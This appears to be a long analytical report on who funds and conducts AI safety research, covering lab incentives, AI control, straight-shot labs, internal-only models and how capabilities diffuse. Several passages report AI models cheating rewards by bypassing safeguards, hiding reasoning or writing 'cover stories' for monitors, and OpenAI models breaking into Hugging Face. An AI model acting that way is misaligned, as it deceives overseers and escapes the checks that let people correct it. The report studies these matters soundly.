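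They expected three topics to remain neglected: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. Research on model organisms involves deliberately building models with flaws such as deception in order to study them. An AI company gains little commercially from this, and the publicity could be bad. In multi-agent safety, no company has much reason to prevent a failure when nobody can say whose system caused it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs reacted to one another and the stock market briefly lost roughly a trillion dollars in value, although no single program was designed to cause a crash. Safety by design might mean abandoning deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, for something less capable at first.

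Delaney and colleagues left the values of the companies' leaders and staff out of their forecast because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics, and because they expected profit to matter more over time. Yet they noted that Anthropic researchers had pioneered work on model organisms against the company's apparent incentives. Google DeepMind had also published work on interacting AI systems, but the search rules missed it.

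*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), the newest count, covers the whole field and not only the labs. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, and counted 2,328 as AI safety. The safety share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Interpretability and alignment training together made up almost half of the safety papers, while 45 were on multi-agent safety, nine on control and five on model organisms.

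In 2026 only about one safety paper in six had a traceable link to a lab, safety group or funder on the list. Researchers without such a link mostly study the same topics as the labs, which is a problem for the comparative-advantage argument. Delaney and colleagues offer a reason for the overlap in interpretability, which suits universities because it does not require the largest models and readily produces publishable papers. Academics have their own incentives, so moving research out of companies will not direct it to neglected problems unless someone deliberately funds work on them.

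Conference papers also give an incomplete picture of what is neglected, because a large part of safety research appears in reports, blog posts and papers that never went to a conference. A comparison of the labs' own publications was incomplete too. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to classify 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share appeared to fall at Anthropic and rise at OpenAI, but a reader pointed out that the comparison had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that labs publish very little of the research that improves their best models, so safety's share of publications is a poor guide to its share of effort.

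Funders may therefore duplicate safety research that a lab is already doing but has not disclosed. Labs could reduce this risk by publishing lists of the safety questions they are not working on, which would reveal fewer secrets than publishing the research itself.

### Problems that appear in use

A model that passes all of its developer's tests can still cause harm when a hospital uses it to sort patients or a teenager talks to it every night. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. A model's answers vary with the question and the surrounding context, and some effects build up only through repeated use. Many businesses also reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets them build it into their own software. Their version may lack the protections in the developer's own app, and little published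 research shows how often businesses add replacements.

The lab cannot test all of this in advance because part of the system does not exist yet. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications, for example, adds its own data, instructions and staff. In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance that made banks manage the risk of error and misuse in the financial models they used, even if another company had built them. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes a system's provider from the organisation that deploys it, and gives deployers of high-risk systems duties such as human oversight and monitoring.

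Strauss and colleagues looked for research on such problems in 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Then they searched all the titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4 percent of the companies' papers matched. Eight company papers dealt with misinformation, compared with 53 university papers. Six company papers and 16 university papers covered how AI might influence behaviour, and none of them studied addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

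These figures are rough because a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The universities did only slightly better, with about 6 percent of their papers on high-stakes areas. If companies neglected these problems only because they had products to protect, the gap should be wider.

Part of the explanation is that the companies hold the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong, while university researchers depend on press reports and a few public collections of chats. Strauss and colleagues therefore propose a disclosure system modelled on financial markets. For high-risk uses, companies would supply privacy-protected logs. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more, and regulators could demand the rest. The companies would receive some legal protection in return, because the logs could help someone sue them.

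A lab can study some safety problems itself, and OpenAI learned much about misuse from its early models. But a lab cannot easily observe how people's behaviour changes as they use a model, such as whether nurses stop checking its advice or a teenager stops seeing friends. Hospitals, banks and independent researchers can study those changes, ideally with the lab's data.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has started to pay for this kind of work. It awarded 20 initial grants of up to £200,000 each for research on what happens when AI becomes part of health care, energy grids and other systems that society depends on (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*).

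### A shared laboratory for safety

The most ambitious proposal is to create a large institution for safety research. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls it the AI Safety Project. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the proposal came partly from within the labs.

The project would resemble ITER, the international fusion experiment, and CERN, which Hassabis uses as a model for building AGI, but it would work only on safety. It would have its own engineers and large amounts of compute, and would get advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. Its researchers would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse.

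Ho and colleagues give two main reasons for doing safety research jointly. Everybody benefits from the research, including those who don't help fund it, so each company or country is tempted to leave the funding to others. A prestigious international project might also attract excellent scientists who would otherwise never work on AI safety. The United States, Britain, the labs and civil society groups would probably start the project, and other countries would join later so that its findings would be taken seriously worldwide.

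But Ho and colleagues worry that the project would draw safety researchers away from the labs that build frontier models. The researchers could lose the close contact that Anthropic also values, and the labs could be left short of experts of their own. Ho and colleagues suggest giving lab researchers advisory roles or dual appointments, in which they would work for both the lab and the project. They also think the problem might shrink if practising AI safety became a separate profession from researching it. Labs would then keep the practitioners, much as a hospital employs doctors who did not develop the drugs they prescribe.

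Dual appointments would help the two institutions share findings, but they weaken the argument from independence. A researcher who is paid by Anthropic or owns its shares still has a financial interest in the company while working at the project. That interest matters little when the researcher is developing a new training method, because other people can test whether it works, but it matters much more when the researcher is deciding whether Anthropic's latest model is safe enough to release. A Safety Project could therefore allow dual appointments for developing methods and bar them for release decisions.

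The project would also need models that labs may hesitate to share for fear of theft or imitation. Ho and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen whether a separate project would be the most effective way to do the research.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows on a smaller scale that a public body can recruit from the labs. In *The Alignment Project*, it reports having more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of those senior hires moved expertise from a lab to a public institution, at least for a time.

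### Who pays for outside research

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which funds research at many institutions instead of building one large laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project's first round, in February 2026, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and awarded grants to 60 projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million fund, and the other backers included Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

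Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients could also get computing time. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues described models as very compute-intensive if their training used tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. The entire fund might have paid to train one such model. Grants of this size can support theory and experiments on existing models, but not a rival to a frontier lab.

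Some of the money does go to work that companies were expected to neglect. One recipient, LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is pursuing safety by design. In the system it is developing, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the checking component has as little capacity as possible to pursue its own aims. Economists at Yale and MIT received a grant to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what those systems should remember or forget. The British government had already committed £59 million through a different agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

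Public money can be unreliable. When AISI announced the grants, it promised to open another round that summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Philanthropy, mostly from one organisation, funds many safety researchers outside AI developers. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers in the conference count. The next largest charitable funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving also supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, with a $36 million grant.

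Labs also pay for some outside research directly. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offered up to $50,000 per grant for safety research on open-weight models, in the form of credits for Tinker, the company's own model-training service. The credits are useful to a small research group and bring the company new users.

Much larger sums may come from the labs' success on the stock market. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to charity, and its seven founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their holdings, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. In September, Stan estimated that the next wave of giving would be $40 billion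 a year. Even a small fraction of that would transform outside safety research, but the donors may prefer other causes.

### Whether lab money undermines independence

The risk of bias is greatest when a lab pays someone to evaluate its model. An evaluator who wants more work has an incentive to set easy tests. Delaney and colleagues note that some financial auditors have been lenient with clients for this reason, and they therefore want governments and philanthropists to support evaluation research however much AI companies spend on it.

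OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project is a different arrangement. AISI staff made the first selection, and outside experts and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. No grant depended on a favourable verdict on one of OpenAI's models. The company could still influence the field by supporting some programmes and not others, and an institute that relied on it for a fifth of every fund might hesitate to offend it. But these risks would be a poor reason to refuse its money for a mathematician studying how training algorithms behave.

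Gifts of shares create a less obvious dependence on the labs' value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the frontier labs lost 80 percent of their value within two years. He lists lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation as exposed, and suspects that other major donors also have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter relayed Claude's estimate of a 10 percent chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

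A safety organisation whose donors hold Anthropic shares also becomes poorer if its own findings frighten Anthropic's investors. This is a weaker form of the conflict of interest that makes the company a poor judge of itself. Donors could reduce it by selling their shares early and committing the money for several years, so that no later finding could affect the grant. Evaluators could also refuse money from anyone with a large stake in a company they judge, though in 2026 that would exclude many of the people most willing to fund them.

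### Whether labs use what outsiders find

Safety methods have to reach working systems, as Anthropic points out, and outsiders have the hardest time getting them there. A safety researcher inside a lab has managers who can argue for putting a new method into the next model, while an outsider has to hope that the right people at the lab read the paper, believe it and find time to act on it.

The history of control research is encouraging. Researchers at Redwood asked how a lab could safely use a model that might be working against it. In one of their schemes, a weaker but trusted model reads the code a stronger model writes and flags anything suspicious for people to review. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from the three labs they reviewed, and knew of only one paper anywhere that used the term in this sense. They predicted that companies would take up the idea if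 outsiders showed it was promising.

The labs did take up control. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AGI safety includes monitoring and access restrictions that should limit harm even if a model is misaligned, and the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues describe measure how well such monitoring works. Unlike other outside ideas, control gave the labs a commercial reason to adopt it, because it lets a company use a powerful model before anyone can prove that the model is trustworthy.

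Companies are more reluctant to follow advice that slows them down. In 2025, METR called for testing models before internal use. OpenAI now describes safeguards for that stage, but only after its models broke into Hugging Face. METR's advice may have shaped the response, but the accident probably made OpenAI more willing to listen.

Strauss and colleagues describe cases in which companies appear to have ignored outside warnings. Families sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, claiming that its bots were addictive by design and encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Meta later loosened its rules to allow explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. OpenAI removed restrictions on generating images of real people, despite well-known concerns about deepfakes. The lawsuits were allegations against a different company, so Meta had no finding about its own product to accept or reject.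 Still, Meta and OpenAI both loosened their restrictions while outsiders were drawing attention to the risks.

These cases expose a tension between two parts of the argument for outside research. Outsiders who concentrate on topics that companies neglect as unprofitable will often produce results that companies have no commercial reason to use. For example, labs could ignore a better way to prevent accidents between rival companies' AI agents for the same reason that none of them developed it.

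Outside safety researchers need someone other than the lab to act on their work. A hospital can refuse to buy a system that fails an independent test, and a regulator can turn a research finding into a rule. Delaney and colleagues think that if safety by design produced promising results, governments might eventually require it for advanced AI. They also suspect that companies avoid research on model organisms partly because convincing demonstrations of deception would make new regulation more likely. The same prospect of regulation is a reason for researchers outside the labs to do this work.

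## The case for giving up frontier capability work or early products

Some people who worry about AI want less frontier development, and they ask organisations that share their worry to stop contributing to it. In the stricter version of this position, these organisations should not build frontier models at all. In the milder version, they may build models but not sell them, so that competition for customers does not determine how fast they develop them. The difference matters because a lab can give up products and still advance capabilities as fast as it can.

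### What safety staff lend to a lab

The case for abstaining begins with the fact that most research at a frontier lab makes models more capable, even though its staff may care a great deal about safety. Even at Anthropic, safety work used only a small share of research compute in one week in July, by the company's own estimate. If nobody yet knows how to control much more capable models, faster progress brings the danger closer. People who help a frontier lab succeed then contribute to that danger, even if they never work on capabilities.

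In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) applies this argument to safety researchers. Ellen doubts that they can catch up, because they look for general ways to contain AI models while other engineers at the same company make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Ellen adds that their methods for inspecting and aligning models help turn those models into products, and that a finding about a dangerous ability can give someone the idea of building it.

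Ellen adds that companies change under competitive pressure. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could sell, OpenAI set up a company and partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Managers can move someone hired for safety research to other work, and that person must comply or lose the job.

The last objection is "safety-washing", in which a visible safety effort helps a lab recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. If this is right, even excellent safety research can do harm by winning the company more talent and trust than the research justifies. Ellen does not measure the effect, but Amodei's race to the top relies on much the same one. Ellen thinks it leads more people with talent to build dangerous systems.

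Other organisations can lend labs respectability too. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, that its job board listed commercial and engineering roles at AI labs as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. The group's own guidance urges enormous care before joining an organisation that might be "a huge force for harm", but Ellen objected that people could click straight through to a job advertisement without reading that warning. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings but disagreed with Ellen's main claim, replying that working at a lab, even outside safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers.

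### If someone else would take the job

The usual reply is that the labs will fill their vacancies anyway. One commenter on Ellen's essay argued that the replacements will on average be less skilled and less motivated by safety. In the commenter's view, the safety-washing will continue, only slightly less effectively, and the company will become less cautious because people who work together tend to converge on shared beliefs.

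The commenter would even encourage worried people to take capability jobs. Capability researchers may see developments that the safety team does not, and can raise the alarm inside or outside the company. Colleagues may also take a worried engineer more seriously than a safety specialist, because worrying about risk is the specialist's job.

Anyone who argues that a worried recruit can make a lab safer by joining, without speeding it up, has to assume two things that are hard to reconcile. The recruit must be ordinary enough to replace easily, since otherwise turning down the job would slow the lab, but must also have unusual influence, since otherwise taking the job would not make the lab safer. Both could be true of a junior programmer with strong convictions, though junior programmers seldom decide what a company trains. That combination is less likely in a brilliant researcher, who has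 influence because the lab would struggle to find another.

People who favour refusing to work at AI labs have to assume either that good researchers are scarce, so each refusal slows a lab, or that many people will refuse together. Ellen relies mainly on collective refusal. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending the labs, Ellen expects a whole community to realise that it may need to restrict the labs' work. Ellen would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join the labs.

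It would be dangerous for researchers worried about safety to leave the labs if the labs carried on regardless. A reader of Ellen's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would really be better with nobody working on safety, or with less capable and less worried people doing it. Ellen began by replying that it depends on what "work on safety" means. The distinction is fair, because a lab can fix the flaws its customers notice and leave the more dangerous ones alone. But it does not show that the labs would neglect the dangerous flaws any less if the worried researchers left.

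The growing use of AI in research weakens the case for an engineer refusing to work at a frontier lab. OpenAI's agents already complete many short research tasks without help. As agents take over more of the work, an engineer who stays away will slow the lab less, but losing someone who might object from inside will matter just as much.

An entire company is harder to replace than an engineer, but how much harder depends on what it does. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that there were more AI companies than ideas, because the success of scaling up one recipe had led the companies to all do the same thing. If he is right, the rivals of a typical lab that dropped out would soon do most of what it would have done, and could hire its staff and serve its customers. A lab with an original idea would leave a larger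 gap, so the case for abstaining is strongest for a company like Sutskever's. How long the gap would last depends on how quickly such ideas reach competitors.

Some critics reject the premise that other developers will carry on whatever happens. A thread in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* disputes a defence of Anthropic that "AGI is coming whether you like it or not". It argues that each company has a strong economic incentive to build a more powerful model unless the model kills everyone, but that the public might not tolerate the risk if it understood what people in the field understand. The thread also questions what good it would do for Anthropic to build a fatal system slightly before OpenAI. Defenders of Anthropic would answer that its system is less likely to be fatal, but nobody can show this in advance.

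A binding limit on all labs would remove the replacement problem, because no rival could take over the work. People who refuse to do the work therefore have good reason to campaign for such a limit too. But people inside the labs can strengthen that campaign. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not have signed as insiders if they had all refused to work at the labs.

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

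Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI's founding statement described it as the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with safe superintelligence as its only goal and only product. It would release nothing until it had built one. The company said this would avoid the distraction of product cycles and insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures, so that it could "scale in peace".

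SSI planned to postpone deployment but still do capability work. In the same statement, it promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead, and to treat the two "in tandem". Sutskever agrees with Anthropic that capability and safety research belong together.

He told Patel that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. A lab with a popular product has to weigh another month of testing against the customers it may lose by waiting. Having no products spares a lab this choice, but it may still fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first.

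Sutskever also thought that having no products left SSI more of its money for research. SSI had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest competitors, but he said that they used much of their computing power to run models for customers and also needed engineers, sales staff and research into product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI alone was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting the cost of serving customers. Sutskever answered that other labs had to divide their research among many projects, and that testing a new idea did not require the largest computers. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64 of the chips available in 2017.

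By the time of this interview, he was no longer sure about the straight shot. When Patel asked whether it was still the plan, he said "maybe" and gave two reasons for changing it. The practical reason was that superintelligence might take a long time. He expected a system that could learn as well as a person, and go on to become superhuman, in 5 to 20 years. The other reason was that he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, where people could see it.

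This second reason reflected a change in Sutskever's thinking over the previous year. He now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance, because he thought people, including most AI researchers, find it very hard to imagine systems that do not yet exist. He said reading an essay about a powerful AI could not compare with watching one do things. He predicted that once AI felt powerful, companies would become much more paranoid about safety, fierce competitors would cooperate on it, and governments and the public would want to act. A lab that hides its best work until the end would delay these reactions.

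Patel also objected that he could not think of another engineering discipline in which people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about it. Aeroplanes and Linux became more reliable because people used them, found failures and corrected them. His argument is persuasive for failures that people survive, but they might not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escaped control. The comparison therefore supports releasing weaker systems first rather than releasing a superintelligence and learning from the results.

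Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. He pictured something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that would go out and learn to be a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished expert. That makes the original plan harder to carry out safely, because if a system acquires many of its abilities at work, its makers cannot fully test those abilities beforehand, however long they wait.

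SSI had not formally dropped the plan by July 2026. In a joint announcement with its new investor, Nvidia, it still called itself a straight-shot lab with one goal and one product (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, was also giving SSI access to new hardware. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expected to have ten times as much compute within twelve months. SSI had no product or revenue, and its valuation was $32 billion. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever's SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives a reported figure of $5 billion.

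A month later, rumours spread that SSI was about to release its first model. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, traced them to a few hints. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in SSI, said that he had access to a new model and that its launch would be the year's most important, but he did not name its maker. Earlier that month, another investor, Gavin Baker, had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model in August. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), from Globes, reported only that the company might be about to unveil a product. These hints fit Sutskever's change of mind, but they do not establish that SSI has abandoned the straight shot.

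### The dispute over internal-only models

SSI planned from the start to withhold its work. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the question of whether to withhold theirs later, when their unreleased models began to alarm staff. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. The story's sources say the models are far more powerful than the public ones, and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

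The sources gave two technical reasons for concern. The first is that under reinforcement learning, a more capable model may get better at earning its rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning before it acts, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working.

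Some people at the companies believe that researchers can fix the problems, while others want to stop training new models. Reserving future frontier models for internal use is a compromise, but a model that deceives its monitors can also do so while working for the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

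Mills does not name the sources or say how many work at each company, so the report cannot show how common these views are. But it does bear on the dispute about joining labs. Outsiders learned about this debate because worried people inside the companies described it. Those people feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests that being there had not given them much control.

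Keeping models internal could also make the race more dangerous, because releases give everyone some idea of where the frontier is. A lab can use each model to help build the next while the public sees only older systems. Lawmakers would then be writing rules for models the labs had already surpassed. Rivals would have to guess how far ahead the lab was, and a company that fears it is losing may cut its own safety work to catch up.

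But releasing a system can also intensify the race. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a fundamentally better learning system, others won't immediately know how it works, but will know that something different is possible and will try to work it out. Keeping the system secret would deny them that knowledge, but the rumours about SSI show how hard such secrets are to keep. A few remarks were enough to start talk of a breakthrough, though they gave no one the evidence to judge it.

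Some of the people in Mills's report favour an arrangement between full release and complete secrecy. The most capable models would stay inside the companies, and outsiders would benefit through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. This could reduce misuse, because a company can restrict a specialised product more easily than a general assistant. It would also leave a few companies as the only users of the full models, so someone outside would still need to check how those companies used them.

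### The cost of having no customers

A lab without products gives up the revenue that pays for its research, and some labs could bear that loss more easily than others. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their newest models internal and live on sales of older ones until a rival released something better. SSI has no older products to sell. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that the company was concentrating on research and that the answer would reveal itself.

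Investors have been willing to wait so far. SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes. But investors can also expose a company without customers to competitive pressure. While SSI was raising money at its $32 billion valuation, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder, then the chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever said that the move gave the co-founder a lot of ready cash and that nobody else from SSI joined Meta. SSI's freedom from commercial pressure therefore depends on its leaders refusing such offers and its investors continuing to support them.

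Internal use cannot fully replace evidence from customers, because a company's engineers do not use a model the way teenagers, hospital staff or criminals would. SSI's team is also small, so fewer people can discover what its systems do in ordinary work.

The loss of public scrutiny may be the most serious of these costs, because outsiders can't test a model they can't use. SSI published no research for two years, 机器之心 reports, and for most of that time its website had little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Nvidia, a supplier with a commercial interest in SSI's growth, was able to examine research that the public could not, getting what the two companies called "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded work before entering their partnership.

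A lab can show what a model does without selling it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results achieve some of what Sutskever wanted from early release, because they let people see how powerful AI has become. But the companies chose which successes to publish, and people can't learn from a correct proof whether the model that found it also tries to evade its monitors. To make that kind of information available, a lab that withholds its models would have to admit embedded evaluators and report accidents and near misses, and deciding not to sell doesn't commit it to doing either.

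## How fast a lab's research reaches its competitors

Even if a lab withholds a model, its competitors can still learn much of what it learned by building it. The lab's researchers publish papers and change jobs, and rivals train on the answers its older models give or notice what has become possible. People on every side of the argument cite the speed of this diffusion. Some think it means that a careful lab's progress becomes everyone's. Others think it makes any one lab's decisions unimportant, or that it lets safety methods reach everyone no matter who invents them.

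### Papers

A paper gives rivals an idea and some evidence that it works, but they still need chips and engineers who can make it work at scale. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, shows how much chips and engineers can matter. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) traces how similar models spread to other developers, using case studies of nine models, including GPT-3.

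DeepMind had trained a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Deliberate copying took much longer. Meta produced the first successful replica, OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. Cottier concluded that compute was the main obstacle, followed by engineering skill. Data and ideas were comparatively easy to get. Waiting also made copying cheaper. Cottier estimated that the compute for the final training run cost Meta $1.7 million and OpenAI $12 million. Meta spent less partly because its newer chips could be up to six times as efficient.

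DeepMind and Google already had the chips and the engineers, but they seem not to have realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably they would improve as they grew. They learned this from OpenAI's paper, which was therefore most useful to OpenAI's strongest competitors, because they could act on it at once.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published, another developer would have needed about six months to match GPT-3's ability or discover the scaling laws behind it, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. He started from trends in training compute, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early. He shortened the estimate after talking to people who had worked on large models, and widened the interval because he knew little about what DeepMind and Google had been planning. The result is an informed guess, and the interval is wide enough that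 publication may have barely affected competitors or sped them up by a year and a half.

OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back its Gopher paper for about nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks this probably slowed diffusion significantly. But other people's software tools, datasets and smaller models gradually supply what a secretive developer withholds, a process he calls a diffusion cascade.

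How much a paper speeds rivals up also depends on how hard its findings were to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that went into two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Barnett used the original papers to estimate the compute behind each one. About half would have been possible for researchers limited to either the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or eight Nvidia H100 chips.

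These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and whatever closed labs have kept secret. The compute behind a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so later innovations may be harder for small groups to find. Still, a lab that keeps such a discovery secret cannot count on being the only one to have it for long. Labs also get many innovations from papers. Of the 17 that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and the other twelve came from elsewhere.

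### Staff who change employer

Researchers who move to a competitor take much of the knowledge that papers omit, such as which ideas failed and how to rescue a large training run that is going wrong. Cottier estimated that in 2022 a developer with about $10 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 using only about four people who had two years' combined experience of training large language models. Today's frontier models take far more people and money, but a new team still saves time if someone on it has done the work before.

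Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether the movement of researchers between labs helps developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. Researchers move from richer labs to poorer ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI, but they also move the other way. The richest labs can outbid the rest. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Hiring therefore probably spreads know-how more among the leading labs than from them to poorer ones.

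Epoch AI gives these moves as examples and does not measure what knowledge the researchers took with them. A researcher who leaves loses access to the old employer's chips, code and colleagues. Knowing how to run an experiment on 100,000 chips is also of limited use at a company with 5,000.

### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. In distillation, the developer asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that "distillation" originally meant a somewhat different technique, which Google researchers devised in 2015 for image and speech systems. Toner added that most people accept academic researchers distilling a company's models, as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

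Epoch AI studied the results of distilling DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97.3 percent on a test of mathematics and 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The largest distilled model scored 94.3 and 62.1 percent, while the smallest scored 83.9 percent in mathematics but only 33.8 percent in science. Distillation evidently transfers a narrow skill to a small model much more easily than it transfers the full range of the larger model's knowledge.

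Epoch AI guesses that distillation (training a model on another model's answers) lets a developer reach a given level across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Only around 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings probably still has to build its own practice environments and run its own reinforcement learning. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use.

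A lab can prevent competitors from learning from its best model's answers by keeping the model internal. If it sells access, it has to let customers query the model, and some of those customers may be competitors.

### The American accusation and the replies

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the developers as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and the models as versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The developers allegedly opened fraudulent accounts, sent requests through resellers that strip out identifying details, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They also allegedly prompted models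 to write out the hidden reasoning behind their answers.

CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also criticized DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because that figure excludes the cost of the distilled data. In the most recent case, the agencies allege that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

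China's government rejected all this. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed the country's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times). Responding to earlier accusations in July, the ministry had maintained that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The six companies did not respond to The Next Web's requests for comment.

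American companies disagree about how the government should respond to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government to act. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of breaching its terms through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026)). In July, Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, urging lawmakers not to confuse distillation, which it said the whole industry needs, with unauthorised copying. Both groups have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

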